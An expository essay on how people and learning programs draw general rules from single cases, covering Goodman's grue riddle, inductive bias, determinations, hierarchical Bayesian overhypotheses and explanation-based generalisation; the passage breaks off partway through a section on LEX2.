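# Drawing general rules from single cases: how learning systems do it and how far the rules can be trusted

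## What it means to draw a general rule from one case

Generalising from a single case means using one observed situation to form a rule about situations not yet observed. People do this all the time. A diner who falls ill after eating oysters may give up that restaurant, oysters, or all shellfish. Computer programs do it too. Some adjust numerical parameters until they fit a set of examples. Others, such as agents built on language models (programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can also carry out tasks), write down a lesson after one task and consult it before the next. Philosophers have long discussed this step, which they call induction, the inference from observed things to unobserved ones. Machine learning researchers encountered it again when they tried to build programs that generalise.

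Many rules fit a single case, and they lead to different choices about what to do next. A learner that settles on one rule must therefore be relying on something besides the case, and anyone who wants to know how far to trust the rule has to find out what.

### One misdirected email, four rules

Someone writes a private email to a friend named Martin and types the first three letters of the name. The mail program completes them with the address of a different Martin, a business contact, and the message goes to him. The writer could draw any of these rules from the mishap, each broader than the one before:

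- Check the address whenever writing to this contact.
- Check the recipients of every message before sending it.
- Check any field that software filled in before an irreversible act.
- Check everything twice.

The misdirected email is a *case*, one observed situation together with its outcome. Each line of the list is a *rule*, a statement that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain outcome or action follows. A *lesson* is a rule that a person or system draws from its own experience and keeps for later use. The *scope* of a rule is the set of situations to which someone applies it. Here the scope widens from one correspondent to all correspondence, then to payments, bookings and prescriptions, and finally to everything. However, the rule about filled-in fields, which reaches many new activities, no longer covers an address that the writer typed by hand.

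A *scope condition* is a condition that must hold for the rule to be right. The rule about filled-in fields includes two: that software supplied the entry and that the act is irreversible. "Check everything twice" includes none, but it needs one, because a second check takes time and is worthwhile only where a mistake would be worse than losing that time.

Reaching any of these rules takes *abstraction*, which means dropping some details of a case and keeping the features or relations thought to matter. The writer drops the friend's name, the hour and the subject of the message, but may keep the fact that a program completed the field. *Generalisation* is applying what one learned from observed cases to unobserved ones. The two usually happen together, but the philosopher John Stuart Mill separated them in *A System of Logic* (1843) with an example from astronomy. When Kepler stated that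 the successive places of Mars lie on an ellipse, he summed up positions that astronomers had already recorded. Mill called this a description, which only has to fit the facts. The claim that the planets tend toward the sun went beyond the recorded positions, so it needed proof. Mill's opponent William Whewell saw both as a single operation, guessing until a guess agrees with the facts, and Mill replied that Whewell had confused invention with proof. By Mill's standard, "a program completed a name and a private message went astray" is a good abstract description of the email. To apply it to tomorrow's messages, someone must add the claim that they resemble the email in the respect that matters.

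A *domain* is a family of tasks that share objects, vocabulary and regularities, such as cooking or web navigation. Going from one message to all messages stays within one domain. Every new message has recipients and a send button, so the terms of the rule still apply, but the new case may not resemble the old one in the ways that matter. An online pharmacy order has no recipients to check, so before the lesson can apply there, someone has to decide what corresponds to the address, perhaps a dose that the website carried over from the previous order. A rule that is sound for email can still fail at the pharmacy if that correspondence is wrong.

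If the writer does catch a wrong dose in this way, the improvement is an example of *transfer*, a change in performance on one task or domain caused by learning on another. Transfer can also make performance worse, as when the same person starts rereading every harmless form and misses a deadline.

The email is then the *source case*, from which the writer draws the lesson, and the pharmacy order is the *target case*, to which the writer applies it. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, wrote out the form of the inference. The source has a set of properties P and also a property Q; the target has P; therefore the target has Q. Davies split this into two steps. The reasoner first infers from the source alone that everything with P has Q, then applies that rule to the target, which has P, and concludes that it has Q. The second step is plain deduction, so all the risk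 lies in the first. Davies had to assume that if similarities are enough to justify the inference for one target, they are enough for every target that shares them. On that assumption, a person who goes straight from the email to the pharmacy order without stating a rule needs the same justification as a person who states one.

### Counting the rules that fit

The case itself contributes little to that step, as a small count shows. Three yes/no features (whether the act is sending a message, whether software filled in a field, and whether the act is irreversible) give 8 possible situations. A rule assigns "check" or "don't check" to each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The email fixes the answer as "check" for one situation, in which the act is sending a message, software filled in a field, and the act is irreversible. That eliminates the 128 rules that assign "don't check"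 to that situation and leaves the other 128.

One situation the writer has not seen is an irreversible payment with an account number that software filled in. Of the 128 remaining rules, 64 give "yes" here, because a rule that does so can still give either answer in each of the six other unseen situations, and 2⁶ = 64. The other 64 give "no". The split is even for each of the seven unseen situations, however closely it resembles the email. Three of the four rules on the writer's list are among the 128. The other, about one contact's address, needs a fourth feature, which raises the number of situations to 16 and the number of rules to 65,536.

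Each further observation of a new situation halves the number of surviving rules, but those that remain are still evenly divided over every unseen situation. After seven observations, two rules are left, and they disagree about the eighth situation. Learning from a thousand cases therefore leaves unseen situations as undetermined as learning from one does, though the problem is harder to overlook with a single case.

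Overall similarity between two cases is not enough to determine which lessons carry over from one to the other. Davies gives the example of someone who inspects a red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have the same proportions, but not the same scratch. Yet both predictions rest on the same similarity, that both birds are red robins. The predictions differ in how the shared properties bear on the property being predicted, which no measure of overall similarity can capture, however well designed. The usual checks on a generalisation do not help either, because a single bird provides neither a count of confirming cases nor any variety among them.

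### Inductive bias

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a machine learner that requires only agreement with its observations can repeat them but has no grounds for any answer about a new case. To answer, it needs what Mitchell called a bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of how learning programs select their biases, quote him as defining this as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the instances. It is now usually called *inductive bias*, a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the observed cases equally well.

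Gordon and desJardins distinguish two kinds of bias. Representational bias comes from which rules a learner can express. A program that describes its experience only in terms of contacts and messages cannot form the rule about filled-in fields. Procedural bias comes from how the learner searches among the rules it can express, for instance by trying short ones first.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, ran the counting argument on a larger scale with actual learners. They used seven yes/no features, which give 128 situations and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. They showed each learner the correct answers for 64 situations and tested it on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ rules that fit all 64 known answers did no better than chance on the rest, as expected from the count. Neural networks,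 trained on the same 64 answers until they made no mistakes on them, did much better when the true rule was simple, meaning that its 128 answers compress into a short description.

To test whether a preference for simple rules was responsible, the team weakened it by drawing the networks' starting parameters from a wider range. The altered networks still fitted the 64 answers but did much worse on the others. They still had some preference for simple rules. Before training, they were about 10²⁵ times more likely to produce one of the simplest rules than an average rule. This preference was too weak because the number of rules grows exponentially with their complexity. If the preference grows more slowly than that, the complicated rules that happen to fit are so numerous that they outweigh the simple ones.

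When the true rule was very complex, every network did poorly. Averaged over all possible true rules, the random picker and both kinds of network perform equally well. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, 1990s results showing that no single learner can be accurate on every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains why the theorems matter so little in practice. David Wolpert's well-known version treats all possible datasets as equally likely, and nearly all of these have no pattern and can barely be compressed, whereas real datasets compress very well. The same paper reports that GPT-3, a large language model, favours number sequences generated by short formulas, and that language models favour simplicity even before training, when their parameters are random. A bias toward simple rules therefore works because most real-world data have simple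 patterns.

Choosing the simplest rule would not have helped the writer of the email much. In the count with three features, the simplest surviving rule gives "yes" in every case, which means "check everything twice".

### Goodman's "grue"

Simplicity has a deeper problem, which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1955 and called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces it with two single cases. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the rule that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no support to the rule that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is good.

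Goodman then defined a new predicate, *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A stone can be grue without ever changing colour. Every emerald examined so far was green and was examined before t, so every one was also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, whether they cover one emerald or a million. For an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

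So far this is the same even split as in the counting argument. A learner might reject "grue" in favor of plainer predicates because its definition includes a date, but Goodman argued that which predicates include a date depends on which words the speaker treats as basic. He introduced a companion term, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the predicate with the date in it. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, and neither grammar nor logic marks either as the natural one. The counting argument started with a list of features already drawn up, but Goodman's point is that someone has to choose that list, and the case does not supply it.

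The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the riddle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He grants that what counts as simple depends on the language, and he compares the grue speaker to a programmer whose language has no built-in multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Such a language is usable, but it is a perverse place to start. Aaronson does not regard this comparison as a solution to the riddle, and it isn't one, because it assumes we already know which languages are perverse.

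Goodman's own solution depends on how people have used predicates in the past. They have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. When two rules have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates wins. This describes how people choose between rules but doesn't explain why the practice succeeds. Goodman didn't seek such an explanation because he thought that no deeper justification of induction was available. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects Goodman's problem with the puzzling errors of image-recognition networks, recounts an evolutionary addition to his solution. On this account, green things look alike to us because noticing them was useful to our ancestors, while noticing grue things was not. That explains where humans got their inductive bias, but it gives less reassurance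 about a learner with a different past.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) distinguishes Goodman's question from the older one of David Hume, who denied that past regularities by themselves justify predictions. Goodman conceded this and asked why we accept some statements as legitimate conjectures and reject others with equal support. The paper also argues that a real solution must cover the choice among scientific models in general, not just rule out "grue".

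### Mill's question

More than a century before Goodman, Mill held that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". He treated an induction as an argument with a premise left out. "John and Peter are mortal, therefore all men are mortal" becomes valid if we add that what is true of John and Peter is true of all men. Someone who decides that a day which once brought luck will always be lucky reasons in the same form as the chemist, but the missing premise is false, as it is in every bad generalisation.

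In Mill's example, a chemist examines one sample of a newly discovered substance and announces its properties. We might doubt that the experiment was done well, but if it was, we believe that the substance behaves the same way everywhere without asking for more samples. By contrast, Mill thought that all the black crows seen since the beginning of the world would not outweigh the word of one reliable witness who had caught a grey one in some unexplored region. Europeans had wrongly believed that all swans were white until they came across black ones. Yet Mill thought most people were right to go on disbelieving Pliny's report of men whose heads grow beneath their shoulders, even though the testimony against such men was, if anything, less unanimous than the testimony against black swans had been.

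Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction," while in other cases "myriads of concurring instances" do little to establish a general rule. He wrote that anyone who could answer would know more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) looked for much of the answer in what people already believe about how alike things of a given kind are.

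## When one observation is enough

One observation can give us a rule if we already believe that things of a kind are alike in some respect, even if we don't yet know what they are like. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, worked out the logic with an example of two used cars. Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX hatchback with a V6 engine, in good condition. John's car is red and worth about $3,500. Someone who has never seen Bob's car can conclude that it is also worth about $3,500, but not that it is red. As with the robin's proportions and its scratched beak, similarity alone cannot explain why one conclusion is justified and the other isn't. The explanation must lie in what we already know about cars.

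### Two Mustangs

Davies and Russell set two requirements for this background knowledge. The first is *justification*, which means that the conclusion must follow from the knowledge and the observed facts together. The second is *non-redundancy*, which means that the conclusion must not follow from the knowledge and the facts about the target case alone, because then the source case would be unnecessary. The rule "every such Mustang is worth about $3,500" provides justification but is redundant, since Bob could apply it to his own car without asking John. Programs that learn by explaining a case have the same redundancy, because their theory already implies the rule they learn. Programs that rely on overall similarity do use the source case, but nothing justifies their conclusion.

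A *determination* meets both requirements. It is background knowledge that one set of features fixes another, without saying to what value. In its simplest form, either all P are Q or no P is Q:

(∀x: P(x) → Q(x)) ∨ (∀x: P(x) → ¬Q(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". P stands for being a 1982 Mustang of this type in good condition, and Q for being worth about $3,500. Bob doesn't know which half of the formula is true until he talks to John. John's car has both P and Q, so the right half is false and the left half must be true. Bob's car has P, so it also has Q. Every step is deductive, but Bob needed to know about John's car to reach the conclusion. Davies gives a similar example from the Golden Gate Bridge. If either all cars leaving San Francisco pay a toll or none do, a driver can find out which by watching one car.

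Most determinations cover many values at once. For these, Davies and Russell borrowed a form from database theory: for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y). In the car example, F is the combination of make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and G is the value. This statement covers every type of car on the market, and each price Bob hears gives him the price for one type. No such rule holds for colour, because two cars can match on all six features and still differ in colour, so Bob can't infer the colour of his car from John's.

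A determination also changes the rule count in the misdirected email example. Suppose the writer knows that only two features affect whether to check: whether software filled in the field and whether the act is irreversible. Every rule must then give the same answer for a payment as for a message, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules instead of 256. The email eliminates eight of them. The remaining eight all give "check" for an irreversible payment with a filled-in account number, whereas the rules remaining in the earlier count split 64 to 64 on that case. The eight still split evenly on each of the other six unseen situations, so the determination extends the lesson to only one new situation.

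Davies and Russell put determinations into a program that answers questions by finding a suitable source case. In their example, the program has to work out what language Jack, a six-foot British man, speaks. It has records of Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman two inches shorter. Giuseppe shares more features with Jack. But the program contains the determination that nationality fixes native language, so it looks only for someone of Jack's nationality, finds Jill and answers "English".

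Davies and Russell promise correct conclusions only "given correct determination rules", so all the risk of generalising from one case lies in the determination. If mileage also affects the price and Bob has driven twice as far as John, the determination is false, and a valid deduction gives the wrong price for Bob's car. Inspecting John's car more closely would not expose the mistake.

### Degrees of likeness

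Many kinds are only partly uniform. The statistical counterpart of a determination is a belief about *homogeneity*, the degree to which members of a kind share a property.

Suppose a learner wants to know what proportion of a kind has some property. Statisticians often describe the learner's initial belief, or prior, with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) spreads belief over all proportions from 0 to 1, where a and b act like counts of imagined earlier cases with and without the property. After one real case that has the property (a "success"), the probability that the next case has it is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). The table compares three priors that each give a probability of 0.50 before the learner has seen any cases.

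| Prior | Next case, after 1 success | Next case, after 20 successes | Next 10 cases all successes, after 1 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.76 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.006 |

Beta(0.1, 0.1) represents the belief that nearly all members of the kind have the property or nearly all lack it. About three quarters of its probability lies on proportions below 5% or above 95%, so the learner mainly needs to find out which end is right, and one case nearly settles that. Beta(1, 1) treats all proportions as equally likely. Beta(10, 10) represents the belief that the kind is mixed, with a proportion somewhere near a half. One case hardly changes this belief, because the prior already counts as ten successes and ten failures. A learner who starts with Beta(10, 10) needs 100 successes in a row to reach an expected proportion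 of 0.92, which a learner who starts with Beta(0.1, 0.1) reaches after one.

The last column matters more for a general rule, which has to hold in many cases. After a single success, ten more in a row are likely under the first prior and very unlikely under the third. If a and b shrink toward zero together, the prediction after one success approaches certainty, and the prior becomes the determination that either all members have the property or none do. Such strong confidence is also easy to lose, since one success followed by one failure turns Beta(0.1, 0.1) into Beta(1.1, 1.1), which is almost flat.

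### Floridium and the Barratos

Nisbett and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They asked 46 University of Michigan students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and encountering three unfamiliar kinds: a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a tribe called the Barratos. Each student read about samples of one size, either 1, 3 or 20, in which every member had the same properties. The floridium burned with a green flame and conducted electricity, the shreebles were blue and nested in eucalyptus trees, and the Barratos men were brown-skinned and obese. The students estimated what percentage of each kind had each property and explained their estimates.

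From one sample of floridium, or one brown-skinned Barratos, the students most often estimated that 100% of the group shared the property. They were more cautious about obesity among the Barratos and about both properties of the shreeble, even when given twenty cases instead of one. The table shows the same pattern, with 0.92 after one success in the top row and 0.75 after twenty in the bottom row.

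The students' explanations fit this account. For floridium's conductivity, 31 students mentioned that samples of an element are alike, and 8 mentioned variation. For obesity, 5 mentioned similarity and 31 mentioned variation. On every question, students who thought the kind was uniform gave higher estimates than those who thought it varied. The students wrote their reasons after their estimates, so some may have been justifying a number they had already picked. But sample size also affected the estimates as the account predicts. It made a large difference for obesity and almost none for floridium, where one case was already enough.

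The students' beliefs about homogeneity may still be wrong, since an unfamiliar group can look homogeneous simply because the observer has seen too little of it. Nisbett and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Quattrone and Jones, in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. They then estimated how many of 100 students had chosen the same. They generalised more from a student at the other university than from one at their own, presumably because they knew less about how much students there differed. When Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment at Michigan, the difference was about the same size, although with their smaller sample it was only marginally significant. They also asked some students to list the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university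 before watching. These students generalised more from a single person than those who had made no lists, although they had learned nothing from the exercise about anyone's taste in music.

### Learning how alike things are

A better source is experience with other kinds. Davies proposed a measure called *uniformity*, which is how often two members of the same familiar kind match, averaged over the kinds. Suppose an explorer sees one green bird of an unknown species and wants to know whether the next will be green. The explorer knows ten other species. In nine of them any two birds match in colour, and in the tenth they match half the time, so the average over species is 0.95. Pooling all the birds instead would bring the figure close to 0.5 if nearly all of them belonged to the variable species. Davies preferred the average over species because the explorer's question concerns a new species,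 not a randomly chosen bird.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same kind of knowledge with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. The person then draws a single black marble from a new bag in the stack. They can reasonably conclude that all the marbles in this bag are black, because each bag in the stack seems to hold a single colour. Goodman called the higher-level statement, that each bag holds a single colour, an *overhypothesis*.

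Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire one. Their statistical model has several levels. The lowest level is the mix of colours in each bag. The level above it describes the whole stack with two quantities, β and α. β is the average mix of colours, and α is small if each bag tends toward one colour and large if every bag resembles the average. When black and white are equally common overall, α = 0.2 corresponds to Beta(0.1, 0.1) and α = 20 to Beta(10, 10). The model estimates α from earlier bags, which in effect selects the row of the table that applies to the next one.

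The team applied the model to the Barratos. They gave it data on 20 members of each of 20 other tribes. In half of the tribes everyone was brown-skinned, and in the other half everyone was white. Given one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model estimated that 99% of that tribe was brown-skinned. A version that could not learn α and β estimated 75%, as if it had no data on the other tribes. Obesity rates in the 20 tribes ranged from 10% to 40%, and giving the model one obese member of a new tribe barely moved its estimate of that tribe's obesity rate from the average of the earlier tribes.

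The way earlier examples are distributed matters as much as their number. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles from uniform bags, varying how many bags they came from. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learned a great deal about those two bags but little about bags in general. Two marbles from each of 32 bags taught it the most about uniformity. One marble from each of 64 bags taught it nothing about uniformity, because one marble can't show whether the others in its bag match it. A learner that has seen only one example of each kind therefore has no evidence about whether one example is enough.

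With two marbles from each bag, the model could become fairly sure how mixed the bags usually are while remaining unsure about any particular bag, because every bag adds evidence about the whole stack. Researchers call this advantage the "blessing of abstraction", and *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) offers it as part of the explanation for how people learn so much from so little data.

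Small children appear to learn overhypotheses too. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues modelled, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four new kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Eight weeks later the children saw one object of a new kind, heard its name and had to pick another of the same kind from three candidates. They chose the one with the matching shape 70% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Children of that age do not normally choose by shape. However, children who had the same training without the names failed to extend the shape rule to new kinds. The model does not predict this failure if the children understood which objects belonged together, and Kemp and colleagues suggest that they may not have.

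### A test with small language models

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for the same ability in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models were small, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, and learned only by predicting the next word in sentences containing invented words. A typical sentence was "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three words before "thing" stood for a shape, a colour and a texture. In the main version of the training text, each of 32 kinds had a fixed shape, while colour and texture varied. Cacioli trained 120 models with eight versions of the text, three model sizes and five random starting points.

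The models always preferred the correct shape word to a wrong one when the noun was familiar. When the noun had not appeared in training, models trained on the main version were right 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Larger models did no better. A Bayesian model like that of Kemp and colleagues estimated α at 0.005 from the same text, so the text did contain the regularity.

But the test with new nouns cannot show that the models lacked the overhypothesis. The models were asked which of two shapes belonged to a kind they had never encountered. Someone who knows that each kind has its own shape still can't tell what shape a "zull" is before seeing one, so they would also score 50%. Likewise, knowing that each bag of marbles holds one colour does not reveal the colour in an unopened bag.

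Cacioli's follow-up comes closer to testing whether models can learn from one observation. When one sentence describing a zull preceded the query, the correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 among the model's predictions to 4.28. It rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the query concerned a different new noun. The sentence had made the models more likely to repeat the shape word without linking it to zulls.

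The models did fail, but perhaps because they could not tell the new nouns apart rather than because they could not form overhypotheses. The nouns had never occurred in training, so the models represented them almost identically, and a model that cannot distinguish "zull" from another new noun cannot link a particular shape to zulls. The rigid sentences may also have encouraged the models to rely on the sentence frame as a shortcut. In a version where some kinds had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, the models scored 98% to 100% on the texture kinds when the query included the usual sentence frame, and 14% to 24% when it contained only the noun. Cacioli grants that more varied text might lead to a different result, and contrasts the experiment with work by Lake and Baroni, who trained a transformer on many small artificial grammars and found that it generalised to new ones much as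 humans do. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general, and even weaker evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

### Determinations are generalisations too

"Nationality fixes native language" is itself a generalisation, and it has exceptions. Davies lists Switzerland, India and Canada, and Davies and Russell had to exclude the Swiss by hand in their program. If one unnoticed exception makes a determination false, the deduction no longer guarantees its conclusion. A traveller whose first Swiss acquaintance speaks German will conclude that the Swiss speak German, just as a traveller who meets one Italian concludes that Italians speak Italian. The traveller can't tell from one conversation that Switzerland is different, because it takes a second speaker to reveal the variation.

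Listing the exceptions helps only with known ones. The statistical version handles unknown exceptions better, since a uniformity of 0.95 already allows for some variable kinds, but it gives up certainty. Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, suggested weakening the claim in another way, by requiring several matching cases instead of one. Diamonds come in several colours, so "the type of jewel determines its colour" is false, and one green emerald does not settle the colour of emeralds. It may still be true that whenever many jewels of one type match in colour, all jewels of that type do. Diamonds are not a counterexample to this weaker claim, because a large sample of them would rarely match. Russell supports the claim with blue sapphires, red rubies and purple amethysts, but sapphires also come in yellow and pink, so even this version needs care.

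The objection is correct that a determination needs its own evidence, but that evidence can come from cases that cannot support the single-case rule. Russell called this the external evidence requirement: a higher-level regularity adds support to a rule only if it has confirming instances that are not instances of that rule. For example, someone who has never been to Japan can be confident that cars there either all drive on the left or all drive on the right. Cars outside Japan cannot confirm this directly, but they support the broader regularity that cars within any country keep to one side, and the confidence comes from that regularity. Similarly, a traveller who meets an Italian named Giuseppe expects other Italians to speak Italian but not to be called Giuseppe, because experience elsewhere shows that people in a country tend to share a language and not a first name.

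The broader regularity rests on further generalisations, and the chain has to end somewhere. Russell thought it ends in plain induction from repeated instances, some of which may have happened through evolution. Kemp and colleagues say much the same of their model. It learns α, but someone must still supply the topmost prior, which they hope to make simple enough that nobody will object.

The philosopher John Norton denies that any general formula for induction can determine when one observation is enough. His *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* uses the example of Marie Curie, who processed several tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. From those specks, Curie described the crystals of radium chloride in general in a few sentences, and Ernest Rutherford soon repeated the description in equally general terms. Chemists could generalize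 from so little because generations of crystallographers had worked out that samples of one salt share a crystal system, a class defined by the axes of the crystal. Samples need not share an exact shape. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but no chemist would conclude that every grain is.

A determination fits this picture as long as we treat it as a fact about crystals, cars or languages that someone had to discover. Norton is warier of numbers like those in the table of priors. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2025), he allows a probability distribution only where facts about the problem support it, for example when someone has drawn a sample at random. Assigning a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior to an unfamiliar kind shows what follows from believing the kind is homogeneous, but gives no reason to believe it.

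Norton also replaces the chain of justifications with a network in which well-tested claims support one another. An investigator may start from an assumption that nothing yet supports, but this creates an "inductive debt": the investigator must later find independent evidence for the assumption or abandon it, along with everything that depends on it. Aristotle derived the four elements from the assumption that matter inherits its properties from its elements. That assumption went without independent support for some two thousand years before chemists gave it up. The email writer who decides that filled-in fields and irreversible acts are what matter has taken on a much smaller debt. The independent evidence could come from mishaps with other people's payments and bookings, but not from rereading the same email.

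## Generalising from an explanation of the case

The email writer could also look for a lesson by working out why the message went astray. An explanation uses only some of the facts about a case, and those facts are good candidates for the conditions of a rule. In the early 1980s several research groups built programs that learned from single examples by explaining them, and Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) gave these programs a common form in *Explanation-Based Generalization*. In their method, the explanation is a logical proof, so the rule depends on the knowledge used in the proof.

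### One cup

Explanation-based generalisation needs four inputs. In the team's best-known example, the program has to learn to recognise cups.

- The *goal concept* defines what the program should recognise. A cup is anything that is liftable, stable and an open vessel.
- The *training example* is one object that falls under the concept, described by its features.
- The *domain theory* is a set of general rules and facts. Here it has three rules: a light object with a handle is liftable, an object with a flat bottom is stable, and an object with an upward-pointing hollow is an open vessel.
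- The *operationality criterion* limits the terms that the finished rule may use. The cup rule is meant for a vision system, so it may mention handles and flat bottoms but not liftability. Without this limit the goal concept would already be an acceptable answer, and the program would have nothing to learn.

The program first proves that the example satisfies the goal concept, extending each branch of the proof until it ends in permitted terms. It then works out the conditions under which the same proof would succeed for other objects.

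| Fact about this cup | Use in the proof | What the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Edgar owns it | none | nothing |
| It has a certain colour | none | nothing |
| It is light | liftable | x is light |
| Handle-1 is part of it | liftable | x has some handle |
| Bottom-1 is part of it and is flat | stable | x has some flat bottom |
| Concavity-1 is part of it and points upward | open vessel | x has some upward-pointing hollow |

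The resulting rule is that anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup. The six facts about this cup have 64 possible subsets, all of which would fit it, and the proof picks out one.

In this example, the second step only replaces the names of particular things with variables: the cup becomes x, and Handle-1 becomes any handle. Mooney and Bennett's *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer* uses examples from STRIPS, an early robot-planning program, to show why this does not always work. In one plan, a robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and pushes a box back into Room 1. Replacing the names with variables gives a rule that requires the box to end up in the room where the robot started. That rule is too narrow, because the robot could use the same actions to push the box into a third room. In another plan, the robot uses a special push that works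 only from Room 2. Replacing "Room 2" with a variable makes the rule too broad.

Mitchell and colleagues avoid both errors by working backwards through the proof from its conclusion and finding what must be true for each step to apply. In another of their examples, a box with volume 1 and density 0.1 sits safely on an end table. In the theory, one object can safely go on another if it is lighter, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 unless there is information to the contrary. From these, the program derives the rule that anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can go on an end table. The rule omits the box's own measurements, and its limit of 5 comes from the theory. A program that only compared examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler relations before it tried this one.

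### What the proof guarantees

The rule follows deductively from the domain theory, so if the theory is true, the rule is right about every object it covers. This guarantee is most useful when the theory is exact. Mooney and Bennett describe a program that watches an engineer design a circuit for "(a or b) and (c or d)" from three NOR gates, each of which outputs "true" only if both its inputs are false. The program proves that the circuit computes the right function. The proof uses the fact that "not (not x or not y)" means "x and y" for any x and y. The program's rule therefore also covers a circuit with different gates in the first stage, and that circuit is certain to work even though the engineer never drew it.

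The guarantee does not extend to objects that the rule doesn't cover. A styrofoam cup without a handle may satisfy the definition of a cup for reasons that the proof never used, and the rule will miss it. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, complained that the method often generalises too little and keeps unimportant details of the example.

The redundancy that Davies and Russell pointed out leads to a more basic objection, that the program has learned nothing if the theory already implied the rule. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the rule was implicit in the theory but consider the objection somewhat misleading. The best strategy in chess follows from the rules, yet someone who has just read them still has nearly everything to learn about playing well. They also point out that the example guides the search. A program that derived cup designs from the theory alone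 would produce every possible design, including many that nobody has made, whereas a real cup leads it to a design that exists.

On this view the benefit is mainly speed, and even that is uncertain, because a learned rule can take more work to apply than the reasoning it replaces. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* traces this extra work in one such learner to information the learner loses when it turns reasoning into a rule. The paper also presents a modified learner whose rules provably never take more work than the original reasoning.

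### Imperfect theories

Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic, for most real tasks, to expect a theory strong enough to support a proof. Economic theory, for example, is *incomplete* and cannot prove why a particular share doubled in price within a year. It can still suggest that the company's cash reserves may matter and that the president's middle initial probably doesn't. These suggestions narrow the choice of rules but don't justify any of them.

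An *intractable* theory implies the answer, but deriving it would take too long. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move is good, but nobody would try to prove from the rules that it is. People instead use approximations, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe, and a proof based on an approximation is only as reliable as the approximation.

An *inconsistent* theory supports conflicting conclusions. The stacking theory assumes that an end table weighs 5, but it also lets the program calculate the table's weight from its volume and density. If the two weights differ, the program can prove incompatible things about the same table, and the rule it learns depends on which proof it happens to find.

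DeJong and Mooney show how a simplified theory can produce a false rule. Their counterexample is a cup with a large suitcase-style handle over the top, like a small pail. It is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow, so it meets the rule's conditions for a cup. But a person can't easily drink from it while holding it by the handle. Adding "can be drunk from" to the definition does not solve the problem by itself, because the problem comes from the interaction between lifting and drinking, which the theory treats separately. A program that checked every possible interaction would be far too slow.

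DeJong and Mooney proposed keeping the simple theory and repairing the rule after a failure. When someone tries to drink from the pail-cup, the program can go back through its proof and find that the hand is in the way because of where the handle has to be for lifting. It can then narrow the rule at that point. They knew of no program that did this yet. Under their proposal, the proof is useful even when its conclusion is false, because it records which assumptions to re-examine, but the program needs a second case to learn that anything is wrong.

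### A test on chess concepts

A program can learn a false rule from a true theory if the rule goes beyond what the program proved. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, found this in LEX2, a program that learned which steps to try when solving integrals. After solving ∫5x²dx, LEX2 proved that moving the constant outside the integral leads to a solution for any integral of the form ∫cxʳdx with r ≠ −1. It then assumed that this step was the best one and recorded it as the step to *prefer* for such integrals. For ∫0x⁴dx the step still works, but it is better to multiply out the zero.

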